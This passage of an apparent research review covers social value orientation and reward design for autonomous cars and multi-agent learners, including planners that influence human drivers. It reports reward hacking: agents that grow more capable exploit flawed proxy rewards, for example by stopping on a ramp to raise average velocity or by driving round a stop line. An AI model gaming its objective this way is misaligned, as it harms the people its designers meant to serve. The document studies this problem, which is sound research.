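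Koev checks each trained car by computing an angle from its average social impact and average own reward. The cars with targets of 0°, 45° and 90° came out at 0°, 30° and 131°. The same calculation on the experts' average results gives about −16°, 8° and 90°. The 45° expert, which weighed its own reward and its social impact equally, therefore produced results that look almost selfish. In the grid world, the car with a target of 0° came out at −42°, close to the standard competitive angle. The other cars had to brake because it ignored them, although its target did not include making them lose.

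Schwarting and colleagues infer angles from trajectories rather than computing them from results, so these figures don't show that the 2019 estimates were wrong. They do show that the harm a driver causes is a poor guide to her intentions. Koev could make the comparison only because the experts were artificial, and reports using them because real datasets don't record drivers' true social intent. The method uses a number chosen by the designer in place of knowledge about how much people care. That choice is an explicit normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

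### Does the motive matter?

Someone who builds planners could reply that a planner doesn't need information about drivers' motives. If the autonomous car is car 1, its planner needs the probability that car 2 will yield. That probability is 73 per cent for both the frightened selfish driver and the considerate one, so a model that confuses them still gives the right probability for both. Schwarting and colleagues' smaller prediction errors on highway merges are therefore useful for planning, whatever their angles measure.

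The reply holds as long as traffic stays like the traffic in the recordings, but autonomous cars may change it. Suppose people learn that these cars always wait at the end of a ramp instead of pushing in. The frightened driver then has nothing to fear and yields in 12 per cent of merges instead of 73, while the considerate driver still yields in 73 per cent. A planner built on the assumption that the frightened driver was considerate would keep predicting gaps that no longer open. Motives also matter to anyone who wants the car to weigh other people's interests as a human driver does, because in this example that weight is 0.6 for the considerate driver and zero for the frightened one.

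### More situations, and better questions

A defender of IRL can also point out that drivers face many situations, and that explanations which agree in one will differ in another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) formalise this idea in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They confirm that even perfect knowledge of a person's best behaviour in one environment does not identify the reward. For people who choose noisily, as the maximum entropy model describes, they show that demonstrations can resolve the ambiguity if they come from sufficiently different environments, or if they show the same person discounting later rewards at two different rates.

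Three explanations of car 2's behaviour show how this could work. The driver could be considerate, with a weight of 0.6 and no fear of a crash. The driver could instead be selfish but frightened, expecting to lose 3 by holding, or could yield at ramps out of habit.

| Situation | Considerate | Frightened | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | Yields | Yields | Yields |
| Car 1 has stopped, so there is no danger, but it still loses 5 by waiting | Yields | Holds | Yields |
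| Car 1 has plenty of ramp left and loses only 1, but the danger is the same | Holds | Yields | Yields |
| Yielding costs car 2 4 units instead of 2 | Holds | Holds | Yields |

Recordings of enough different ramps could include all four situations, though an analyst would have to identify them correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies, because the table assumes that each driver judges her situation accurately. A frightened driver who thinks a stopped car might lurch forward would also yield to it, and would look considerate. Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing people in more environments need not resolve this kind of ambiguity. But in practice, the rival explanation requires another specific error for each new situation, and most people would eventually stop believing it. Rejecting it on those grounds is itself a normative assumption, though a modest one.

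Experiments can create these situations on purpose. In a driving simulator, researchers could vary the danger to car 2 while keeping car 1's loss the same, and then do the reverse. They could tell participants what the other driver will do, which removes differences in belief, and change the road markings to see how much yielding depends on priority. The same people could drive on the ramp and in the lane, and also complete the slider measure, where no crash is possible. Asking them why they yielded would help too, although people may give the most flattering reason, and those who act out of habit may not know.

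If estimated angles measure concern, people who share more money should also have higher angles behind the wheel. A driver's angle should be similar whether she is merging from a ramp or already in the lane, once the model includes the pressure of the ramp ending. It should also stay about the same when her own car is not in danger. If it falls to near zero, she was mostly protecting herself. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may be less afraid than they would be on a road. Researchers would therefore need to check simulator results against recordings of the same people in their own cars, with enough merges per person to compare dangerous ones with safe ones.

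## Does an agent that gets better at its own task get worse for others?

If an autonomous car's planner correctly predicts that a driver will brake, the car can cut in front of her, whether she brakes out of kindness or fear. Better prediction could therefore make the car worse for other people on the road. The same could happen with any agent whose objective omits other people's losses, because greater skill gives it more ways to gain at their expense.

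An agent gets better at its task by considering more plans or predicting their results more accurately, which lets it pick one that scores higher on its objective. If the objective contains only the agent's own reward, that plan may help others, hurt them or not affect them. A less skilled agent may spare other people only because it hasn't found a way to increase its reward by hurting them, and that protection disappears as it improves.

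In the merge, better planning by one car can lower or raise the two cars' total loss. Let the autonomous car be car 1, on the ramp. If it edges into the lane, a selfish car 2 brakes to avoid a crash and loses 2. A simple planner assumes that car 2 will keep its speed whatever car 1 does, so it waits. A better planner predicts the braking and edges in. On a short ramp, where car 1 would lose 5 by waiting, this reduces the total loss from 5 to 2. On a long ramp, where car 1 would lose only 0.5 by waiting, the better planner still edges in, and the total loss rises from 0.5 to 2. Giving car 2's loss a weight between 0.25 and 2.5 would make car 1 wait on the long ramp and go on the short one.

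### A planner that predicts how people will react

Sadigh, Sastry, Dragan and colleagues built a planner of this kind in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They presented it as an alternative to simply keeping out of other drivers' way, which they considered defensive and hard for those drivers to interpret.

The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

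response to a plan = the human actions that maximise the human's reward, given that plan

chosen plan = the plan that maximises the car's reward, given the human's response to it

The researchers learned the human's reward function beforehand by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Like Sun and colleagues' courteous car, this car plans as if the human will make her best response to its plan, and it replans after every action.

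In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), Dragan gives three reasons for using a simpler model instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium. Solving the full game takes too long, the game may have many equilibria with no indication of which one the person is playing, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. The simpler model in effect always makes the car the leader.

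The human's reward appears only in the inner step, where the planner uses an estimate of it to predict her actions. Her reward doesn't count when the planner scores the car's plans. In simulation, the car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down and blocked two lanes to make her move into a third. A planner that treated her as a moving obstacle merged behind her. At an intersection, when the researchers gave the car a higher reward if the human went first, it backed up slightly to encourage her to go. Nobody had programmed any of these manoeuvres. The same method produced both the aggressive merge and the courteous backing up because the car's reward function was different in each case.

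The researchers also tested the planner with people in a driving simulator. According to Dragan, the car earned significantly more reward than when it treated people as obstacles, so they reacted roughly as the model predicted. But the car's reward doesn't measure whether the people were worse off. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes such driving as more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer. That is plausible for a car that would otherwise stop at the end of a ramp and block everyone behind it, but less so for one that cuts in to save its passenger half a second. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term, which Dragan helped to develop, adds the other driver's loss to the outer step.

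Dragan's work with robot arms shows that influencing people can also help them. In one experiment, a robot handed a person an object to put down somewhere else. People tended to choose the grasp that was most comfortable at that moment, even if they then had to twist an arm to put the object down. The robot predicted this and held the object so that the comfortable grasp also suited the next step. It solved the same kind of nested problem as the car, but its reward was the person's comfort, so predicting people better made it more helpful to them.

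### Making people brake in order to learn about them

A planner also has a reason to disturb people when it is uncertain about them. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues designed a car that provokes a reaction from a nearby driver to find out whether she is attentive. It nudges into her lane, brakes in front of her or inches into an intersection. An attentive driver responds clearly, while a distracted one may not respond at all.

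The car's reward at each step is

reduction in uncertainty + λ × reward for its ordinary goals

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the car's belief about the driver. If the car starts with a 50 per cent probability that she is attentive, the entropy is 1 bit. If her reaction raises that probability to 90 per cent, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, a gain of about 0.53 bits of information. The car's ordinary goals include avoiding collisions, but the formula doesn't subtract anything for her discomfort or delay.

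Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, paying attention in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. The car that probed them identified whether they were distracted more accurately than one that only watched, because attentive and distracted drivers behaved much alike until the car did something they had to react to. The car also used what it learned to adjust its driving. When it nudged towards a distracted driver, it moved back into its own lane, and at the intersection it backed up to make room.

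The extra knowledge can make the car safer, and the driver benefits if it learns to keep clear of her while she looks at her phone. But she bears some of the burden of collecting it. A short nudge may be fair when the car really needs to change lanes, but if every car in dense traffic probed every neighbour, people would often brake unnecessarily. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would accept being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

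### A larger network that stops the merging car

These experiments compared planners that reason in different ways. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when an agent becomes more capable but its objective stays the same. They varied the size of the agent's neural network, how finely it could choose its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time, using four simulated environments and nine *proxy* rewards. A proxy is the reward the agent optimises in place of the *true* reward, which represents what the designers want.

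One environment was a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward depended on how long people's journeys took. One of the proxies instead used the cars' average velocity, which is closely related because faster cars usually arrive sooner. The controlled car merged when it used a smaller network, but with a larger one it stopped on the ramp and let the highway traffic pass.

Stopping can score higher than merging when the proxy is average velocity. Suppose nine cars are travelling on the highway at 30 metres per second and a tenth car is on the ramp. If it merges and all ten cars travel at 24, the average is 24. If it stops and the other nine continue at 30, the average is 27, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

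The result is often relevant to selfish driving, but here the stopped car harms its own passengers and benefits the drivers on the highway. As with a car that cuts in, the objective undercounts somebody's loss, and a more capable agent finds a plan that exploits the omission. Designing a car's objective around traffic as a whole isn't enough to protect everyone if the objective measures traffic by something like average velocity.

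Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behaviour as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. An abrupt change makes sense in the highway example, because stopping is a different strategy from merging, and gradual improvement in merging would give no warning of it. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions and suggest developing detectors for aberrant policies. The remaining four proxies did not produce the problem, so a flawed objective doesn't always become dangerous as agents improve.

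*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple mathematical account of why optimisation can magnify a flaw. It concerns AI systems trained on people's preferences, but the formula also applies to driving:

reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The spurious feature is something that earns reward without making the result better, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. Suppose a considerate plan scores 1 for true quality and 0 for the spurious feature, and a pushy plan scores the reverse. If α is 0.4, the considerate plan has a reward of 0.4 and the pushy plan 0.6. Let the agent choose each plan with a probability proportional to exp(*k* × reward), where a larger *k* means stronger optimisation:

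| Strength of optimisation, *k* | Chance of the pushy plan if α = 0.4 | Chance of the pushy plan if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Stronger optimisation makes the agent worse in one column and better in the other. With only two plans, the result depends on which one the flawed reward ranks first. A real car has a vast number of possible plans, and an objective may rank the familiar ones correctly but still give its highest score to a bad plan that only a very capable agent would find. For example, Sisask and colleagues' self-play cars avoided the penalty for a red light by driving round the end of the stop line.

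### Reasoning about the other player

The crossing game that Yang and colleagues used to study social norms offers a recent test with live people. Besides the agents described in the section on conventions, they trained one to copy a language model that was told to infer the other player's intention before acting. In the tests with recorded players, this instruction did not significantly reduce the risk of a collision compared with a plain description of the game, although it should have improved coordination.

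In live play, the agent's own score was close to that of the agent with the three principles, which did only 9 per cent better. But the combined score of agent and human was 51 per cent higher with the three principles. Most of the difference therefore went to the human. The percentages in the study, together with the human partners' average of 68 points, allow a rough reconstruction of all the scores:

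| Agent's instructions | Agent's score | Human partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | 21 | 10 |
| Infer the other player's intention | 48 | 32 |
| Put avoiding a collision first | 47 | 60 |
| Follow the three principles | 52 | 68 |
| Two humans, for comparison | 42 | 42 |

The agent that inferred intentions scored about 6 points more than a person in the human pairs, and its partner scored about 10 points less. This fits the worry that a more capable agent is worse for others. But both sides did better with this agent than with the one that had only a description of the game, because the simpler agent got into so many damaging conflicts.

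Yang and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning. Those that optimised only the game's score performed poorly, and the principles still worked when the researchers added them as reward terms. An agent that pursues only its own score may therefore score lower than it could. However, the game penalised collisions so heavily that any agent helping its partner avoid them also helped itself.

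### A narrow road where concern for the other driver pays

*A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) reports a similar result in a simpler game. A human and an agent start at opposite ends of a road six squares long and want to get past each other. Either can step down into a margin to let the other by, but can't advance while there. Both choose their moves at the same time. Each player loses 1 point per step and gains 30 on arrival. If they collide, each loses 100 points and the game ends.

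There are two equilibria, one in which the agent always advances and the human steps aside, and one the other way round. Most people followed neither strategy. The researchers therefore used recorded games to estimate how often people chose each move in each situation, and computed the best policy for the agent against this model. They gave the agent an objective with two parts:

objective = β × agent's outcome + (1 − β) × human's outcome

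A purely selfish agent has a β of 1. To choose β for their socially aware agent, which they call SARL, Shapira and Azaria used the correlation between the two players' scores in the recorded games:

β = (1 − correlation) / 2

This gave a weight of 0.13, so SARL counted the human's outcome nearly seven times as much as its own. Its social value orientation angle was about 82°, close to pure altruism. The researchers still call it selfish because they chose the weight to raise the agent's own score.

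Of the people recruited online, 446 finished the experiment, each playing a single game. The table compares each agent's actual score with the score predicted by the model of human behaviour. The careful and aggressive agents follow fixed strategies, one from each side of the equilibrium.

| Agent | Predicted score | Actual score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −6.2 | −16.3 | −18.4 |
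| Careful | −14.4 | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| Selfish (β = 1) | 14.5 | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| Equal weights (β = 0.5) | 12.3 | −2.4 | −4.1 |
| SARL (β = 0.13) | 7.6 | 15.9 | 17.1 |

SARL was the only agent with a positive average score, and people also did best with it. Most of the improvement probably came from avoiding crashes. If a safe crossing is worth about 23 points, the scores imply a collision in roughly 6 per cent of SARL's games and 22 per cent of the selfish agent's.

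A collision lowers each player's reward by 100, so it lowers SARL's objective by 100 at any β. The weight changes how much each player's delay matters. Once the human has arrived, each further step that SARL needs lowers its objective by only 0.13, compared with 1 for the selfish agent. SARL therefore loses little by waiting for somebody whose next move is uncertain.

The selfish agent failed because it relied on an inaccurate model of people. It chose the policy with the highest predicted score, and the prediction was almost 20 points too high. A policy often scores best under a flawed model partly because of the model's errors. Shapira and Azaria reason that when people depart from the model, they usually do so to improve their own results, so these departures do less harm to an agent that already favours those results.

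This explanation limits what the experiment can establish. With a perfect model of human behaviour, the selfish agent would by definition get the highest possible score for itself, and any weight on the human's outcome could only lower that score or leave it unchanged. Consideration improved the agent's own score because the agent was bad at predicting people. As prediction improves, that reason for consideration weakens, and a manufacturer that cares only about its own cars' performance could decide to stop making them considerate.

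Moderate consideration also made little difference, as the agent with equal weights scored about the same as the careful one. Complete altruism served the agent badly, because with a β of 0 it stepped into the margin and never left. People rated SARL the least aggressive and most generous agent, but also the least predictable apart from one that moved at random. That would be a drawback on a real road, where Schwarting and colleagues consider predictability essential. Each person played only once, so nobody had the chance to learn that SARL would usually make way.

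A driving simulation gave a more encouraging result for equal treatment. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal and colleagues (2018) had 21 people share a two-lane highway with an autonomous car, where each vehicle had to move into the other's lane. They tried six settings of a "selfishness factor", and both vehicles merged faster when the factor balanced their rewards. Here too, the drivers' interests largely align, because each is in the other's way until they settle who goes first.

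### Cars that smooth the traffic behind them

Drivers in heavy traffic also have common interests. When a driver brakes slightly, the driver behind often brakes a little harder, and the disturbance can grow until cars further back stop. These stop-and-go waves can appear without an accident or a bottleneck. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb the disturbance before it reaches the cars behind. It also uses less fuel and wears its brakes less.

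Stern and colleagues demonstrated this with real cars in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018). People drove 22 cars round a circular track, and stop-and-go waves formed repeatedly. When the researchers controlled the speed of one car, the waves died down. However, being considerate required unusually little sacrifice on the ring. Nobody could overtake, so all the cars had to travel at the same average speed, and the controlled car could not gain by driving aggressively or lose its place by leaving a gap.

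On a highway, other drivers can move into the gap. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities, companies and public agencies ran 100 cars with experimental cruise control in the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The team has since reported a trend towards lower fuel consumption among vehicles close behind the controlled ones. The test was closer to ordinary driving than the ring experiment, but its results are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the 100 cars.

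Driving to save fuel can differ from driving to help the traffic behind. In *Learn2Drive*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) simulated a car whose cruise control can favour either goal. A neural network sets the car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the relative speed of the car in front, so the car doesn't need to communicate with other vehicles. They trained the network with the social value orientation formula, using energy efficiency as the car's own reward and replacing the other driver's reward with the stability and efficiency of the traffic behind.

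When the researchers shifted the car from saving its own energy to helping the traffic, the average speed of what they call downstream vehicles rose by at least 38 per cent, and the oscillations weakened.

The 38 per cent improvement is measured against a car that minimises only its own energy use. Such a car may accelerate very gently and hold up everyone behind it, so part of the improvement may reflect how inconsiderate it was. The simulated drivers also followed a standard mathematical model, and people might react differently. But the experiment shows that a goal as harmless as saving energy can conflict with other people's interests, and that a car may have to give up some efficiency to let traffic move.

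### When consideration costs something

In the original merge, car 2 is already in the lane and car 1 will wait if it has to. Car 2 loses 2 by yielding and nothing by holding, so it has no incentive to be considerate. Better predictions won't change that, and a perfect prediction that car 1 will wait only makes holding safer.

Shapira and Azaria's formula makes an agent generous when generosity helps the agent, but not when someone else needs it to give something up. On their narrow road, the players' scores had a correlation of about 0.74, mainly because a crash ruined both. In the merge, car 2 loses only when it yields, and car 1 loses only when car 2 doesn't yield. The correlation is therefore −1 and β is 1, so the formula would make car 2 completely selfish.

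Repeated encounters could make yielding worthwhile. If being let in later would save a car 5, letting someone in now is worthwhile when it raises the chance of that happening by more than 40 percentage points. Few private drivers could expect such a benefit from strangers they will never meet again. A company with thousands of similar-looking cars might do a little better, since people can learn how its cars behave and treat all of them accordingly. But people might also learn to exploit the cars. Liu and colleagues cite work by Wang that shows how attackers could take advantage of a car's prosocial control system.

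Automation can also change whether people return favours. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. They recruited 300 people online and paired them to drive small robotic vehicles by remote control in a coordination game where giving way helped the other person. Some participants had automatic braking, some had automatic steering that avoided collisions, and others had no assistance.

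People gave way more often with automatic braking, but with automatic steering they pursued their own interests and did not develop a pattern of taking turns. This behavior continued after the researchers switched the steering assistance off. Allowing people to communicate helped in other conditions, but those with automatic steering rarely did so.

The researchers suggest that automatic braking supports people's decisions about who should go first, while automatic steering takes over those decisions. When two drivers must settle this themselves, each has a reason to notice what the other did last time and respond in kind. If the vehicle will swerve anyway, they don't need to reach an understanding. The steering system was good at preventing collisions and did not benefit at the other driver's expense, but it made people less considerate by removing a danger that had given them a reason to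 cooperate.

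## How should an agent weigh many others at once?

Most formulas for considerate driving weigh a car's loss against that of one other driver. But when car 2 brakes to let car 1 in, the cars behind car 2 have to brake as well. Car 2's designers need to decide whose losses count, how to compare them, and how to combine them into one figure to weigh against car 2's own loss. Sun and colleagues designed their car to be courteous to a single human and left courtesy to several people for later work. They expected courtesy to everyone on a busy road to be difficult, but easier for a car that only tries to avoid causing inconvenience than for one that tries to maximise everybody's utility.

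### One merge under three rules

Car 2 still loses 2 if it yields, and car 1 still loses 5 if car 2 holds its speed. Each car following car 2 now loses 1 if car 2 yields. Car 2 adds its own loss to a single figure for the others, with equal weight on each. The figure for the others could be the sum of their losses, the average, or the largest loss.

| Followers | Figure for the others | Total if car 2 yields | Total if car 2 holds | Car 2's choice |
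|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sum | 2 + (0 + 1 + 1) = 4 | 0 + (5 + 0 + 0) = 5 | Yields |
| 2 | Average | 2 + 2/3 = 2.67 | 0 + 5/3 = 1.67 | Holds |
| 2 | Worst-off | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Yields |
| 4 | Sum | 2 + (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 6 | 0 + (5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 5 | Holds |
| 4 | Average | 2 + 4/5 = 2.8 | 0 + 5/5 = 1 | Holds |
| 4 | Worst-off | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Yields |

When delays are summed, two more small delays are enough to outweigh car 1's large one. Under the worst-off rule, the number of cars delayed doesn't matter, so car 2 would still yield with a hundred cars behind it.

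The average makes car 2 the least considerate because it gives car 2's own loss as much weight as everyone else's together. With two followers, each other driver counts for a third as much as car 2, and with four, a fifth. Even bystanders can change the result. If nobody is following car 2 but the average includes two cars in a far lane that neither choice affects, the combined loss is still 2 for yielding but only 5/3 for holding, so car 2 holds. The presence of those two cars does not seem a good reason to give car 1's loss less weight.

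Researchers who apply social value orientation (SVO) to groups still often use the average, so an SVO angle means little unless they say how they combined the others' rewards. If car 2 has two followers, it yields at angles above about 34° when those rewards are summed, but only above about 63° when they are averaged.

### Whose losses count

The sum also depends on how far back car 2 looks. Car 2 holds if it counts all four followers, but yields if it counts only cars within 50 metres and two of the four are further away. Such a limit is practical because a car can't predict what its braking will do to someone half a kilometre behind. But if the braking starts a stop-and-go wave, most of the harm may fall on cars beyond the limit.

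Designers also have to choose between counting vehicles and counting people. If one of two followers is a bus carrying 30 people who each lose 1, the total loss from yielding is 33 instead of 4. A car usually can't see how many people are in another vehicle, but it can recognise a bus.

### Where the rules come from

Welfare economics studies how to judge whether one outcome is better than another for a group of people. The utilitarian approach is to add up everyone's gains and losses, counting each person's equally. The economist John Harsanyi defended this approach by asking what somebody would choose without knowing which person in the group she would be. With four followers there are six cars. A person with an equal chance of being in any of them would expect to lose 1 if car 2 yields and 0.83 if it holds, so she would want it to hold.

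The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in such a position would guard against the worst outcome instead. Economists associate him with the *maximin* rule, which, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe it, measures a group's welfare by the utility of its worst-off member. The rule inspired the version of their kitchen agent's reward that gives priority to whoever would be worst off. Rawls, however, was writing about the basic institutions of a society. The worst-off rule in the table considers only who loses most in one merge, and that person may otherwise be among the most fortunate on the road. To apply maximin to people's whole lives, a car would have to know whose life was going worst.

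Other economists start from the observation that many people dislike unequal outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for such preferences in 1999:

utility = own reward − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The shortfall is how far another person is ahead, and the lead is how far another person is behind. Each counts as zero if it doesn't apply, and both are averaged over all the others. People often describe α as envy and β as guilt. In the original merge without followers, a driver of car 2 who feels guilt but no envy yields if β is above 0.4, the same threshold as for *w*. With two followers, β has to exceed 1.2, because the guilt is averaged over more people. Envy makes yielding even less attractive, since yielding puts everyone else ahead of car 2. If α and β are equal, the threshold without followers rises to about 0.67.

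This form of inequality aversion compares others only with the agent itself, not with one another, so car 2 wouldn't care how a loss was divided between two followers who both ended up better off than it. An envious agent can also raise its utility by making someone else worse off without helping anybody.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

All of these rules require comparing losses between people, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call a classic philosophical problem. A ten-second delay may matter much more to a driver who is late for a hospital appointment than to one on a Sunday outing.

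Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how comparing raw rewards can backfire when people's situations differ. In their prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can cooperate with the other or defect. The second prisoner has a prior conviction, which adds five years to her sentence whatever the two choose. The table gives the sentences in years, with the first prisoner's listed first.

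| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **First defects** | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

If both cooperate, the second prisoner serves five years more than the first. If she defects while the first cooperates, the gap shrinks to two years. A dislike of being behind therefore gives her another reason to defect, although researchers build such preferences into agents to encourage cooperation.

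Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's outcomes from 0 for its own worst to 1 for its own best. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners then score 0.67 when they cooperate, while a prisoner who defects against a cooperator scores 1 and the cooperator scores 0. The rescaled scores show who is taking advantage of whom. In games where agents' best and worst outcomes differed, they report that cooperation emerged faster than with existing methods.

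However, rescaling can't establish whose loss is larger. In the original merge, car 2's losses range from 0 to 2 and car 1's from 0 to 5. After rescaling, each car loses 1 in its worse outcome, so yielding and holding become equally good and car 2 no longer has a reason to give way.

### Guilt and envy in learning agents

Researchers have tested several of these rules on groups of agents that learn by trial and error in simple computer games. In these games, called *sequential social dilemmas*, whether an agent cooperates depends on its behaviour over many steps instead of a single choice. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents Fehr and Schmidt's preferences in two such games. Because agents earn rewards at different moments, each agent compared running totals that gradually discounted older rewards.

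Groups of five agents collected apples worth 1 point each. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to remove waste from the water supply, which earns nothing. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that has been stripped. Agents in both games could fine each other, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the agent receiving it. Purely selfish agents did badly in both games.

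Guilt helped most in Cleanup. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned and the group earned far more. Envy made no such difference there, since a fine does not make cleaning itself more attractive, but it was more effective than guilt in Harvest. A single envious agent out of five could preserve the apples by fining those that took too many, though the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had gained.

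Both preferences seem to have worked partly by making learning easier. A selfish agent struggles to connect the apple it eats now with an empty field hundreds of steps later, whereas guilt or envy changes its reward immediately. When the researchers delayed that part of the reward, the benefit disappeared. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an immediate penalty helps agents learn than that equality is the right aim.

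### Groups of altruists and mixed groups

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether everyone in a group should have the same preference. They used Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Each population had 30 agents, and five of them at a time played together. An agent's angle described the division of rewards it wanted to see:

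utility = own reward − *w* × |target angle − observed angle|

observed angle = arctan(average of the others' rewards / own reward)

Here *w* sets how strongly the agent cares about the division. An agent at 45° wants the others' average earnings to equal its own, and an agent at 90° wants them to earn everything. The angles have a different meaning in the driving formula, where a driver at 45° wants the largest total and doesn't mind how the two drivers share it.

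The researchers trained some populations in which every agent had the same angle and others in which the angles were spread around an average. They measured equality on a scale from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
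| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The all-altruist populations earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally, with most agents specialising in helping while a few took nearly all the rewards. Even when every agent prefers that others get the apples, some agent has to eat them. Two altruistic drivers have a similar problem when each waits for the other at a crossing. A designer who looked only at total reward would have judged the altruists the best population in Harvest and missed that most of them got little.

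McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations do better when equality is taken into account. The typical agent in a mixed population earned more, with a median reward of 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But they trained no population with every agent at 75°, so the best mixed populations may have done well because their average angle was high but below 90°, rather than because they were mixed. At an average of 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference.

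Training with a diverse population may better prepare a newcomer. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that agents with different social value orientations developed usefully different behaviour in a range of games. An agent that learned to respond to this variety coped better with unfamiliar partners in some situations but not all.

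### Letting simulated traffic choose the angle

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, brought group preferences back to the road. They trained cars in five simulated scenes, with up to 40 cars in each at the start. Each car maximised

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × average reward of the cars within a set distance

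The training program, rather than the researchers, set φ. The cars first learned to drive with angles drawn from a bell curve, and the program then adjusted the curve in whichever direction raised the average reward of all the cars. It repeated both steps throughout training. A car's own objective therefore extended only to its neighbours, while the average reward of all the cars determined how much weight it gave them. Philosophers make a similar distinction when they judge a general rule by its effects on everybody instead of asking people to calculate those effects each time they act.

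The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination, averaged over eight runs.

| What each car's reward counted | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own outcome | 71 | 60 | 83 | 72 | 61 |
| Average of nearby cars | 66 | 67 | 57 | 72 | 6 |
| Average of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Itself and nearby cars, with a learned angle | 74 | 79 | 86 | 80 | 65 |

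The cars trained on everyone's average reward never learned to drive. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of connecting one car's behaviour with the average. In the original merge, yielding reduces the total loss by 3, but among 40 cars this changes the average by only 0.075, while the other 38 cars raise and lower it for unrelated reasons. A designer may therefore have to train the car on something else while still accepting the utilitarian sum as the right standard, since the failure is no argument against caring about everyone equally.

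The improvement over selfish training was largest at the intersection, where selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked it. At the roundabout, the improvement was no larger than the variation between runs. With the learned angle, about a fifth of the cars still failed at the intersection. All the cars in the traffic were trained the same way, so the results don't show which angle would be best among people.

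### Judging others by one's own experience

All of these experiments used the other agents' exact rewards to train each agent. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out that autonomous cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Their agents instead learn to predict their own rewards from what they observe and do, then apply the same model to what happens to others. For example, an agent that has learned how much reward it gets from an apple predicts that its neighbour would get the same amount.

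This worked well in Cleanup and in *Escape Room*, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. The best of these agents did as well as agents that knew the others' true rewards. With inequality aversion, they produced even more in Cleanup, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, knowing the true rewards led to a higher total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

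The most productive groups often left somebody with almost nothing, so Mohamed and colleagues also judged groups by *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's outcomes instead of adding them. If two agents get 10 and 0, the sum is 10 and the product is 0. If they get 4 each, the sum is 8 but the product is 16. Nash welfare therefore penalises neglect of any one agent but, unlike maximin, still counts everyone else's outcomes.

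The method works best when everyone wants the same things, as they did in the main experiments. A car that evaluated a cyclist's situation by its own reward function would treat a close pass as no worse for her than for another car. The kitchen agent that didn't disinfect the room because it had no allergy made the same kind of mistake.

### Language models that share a resource

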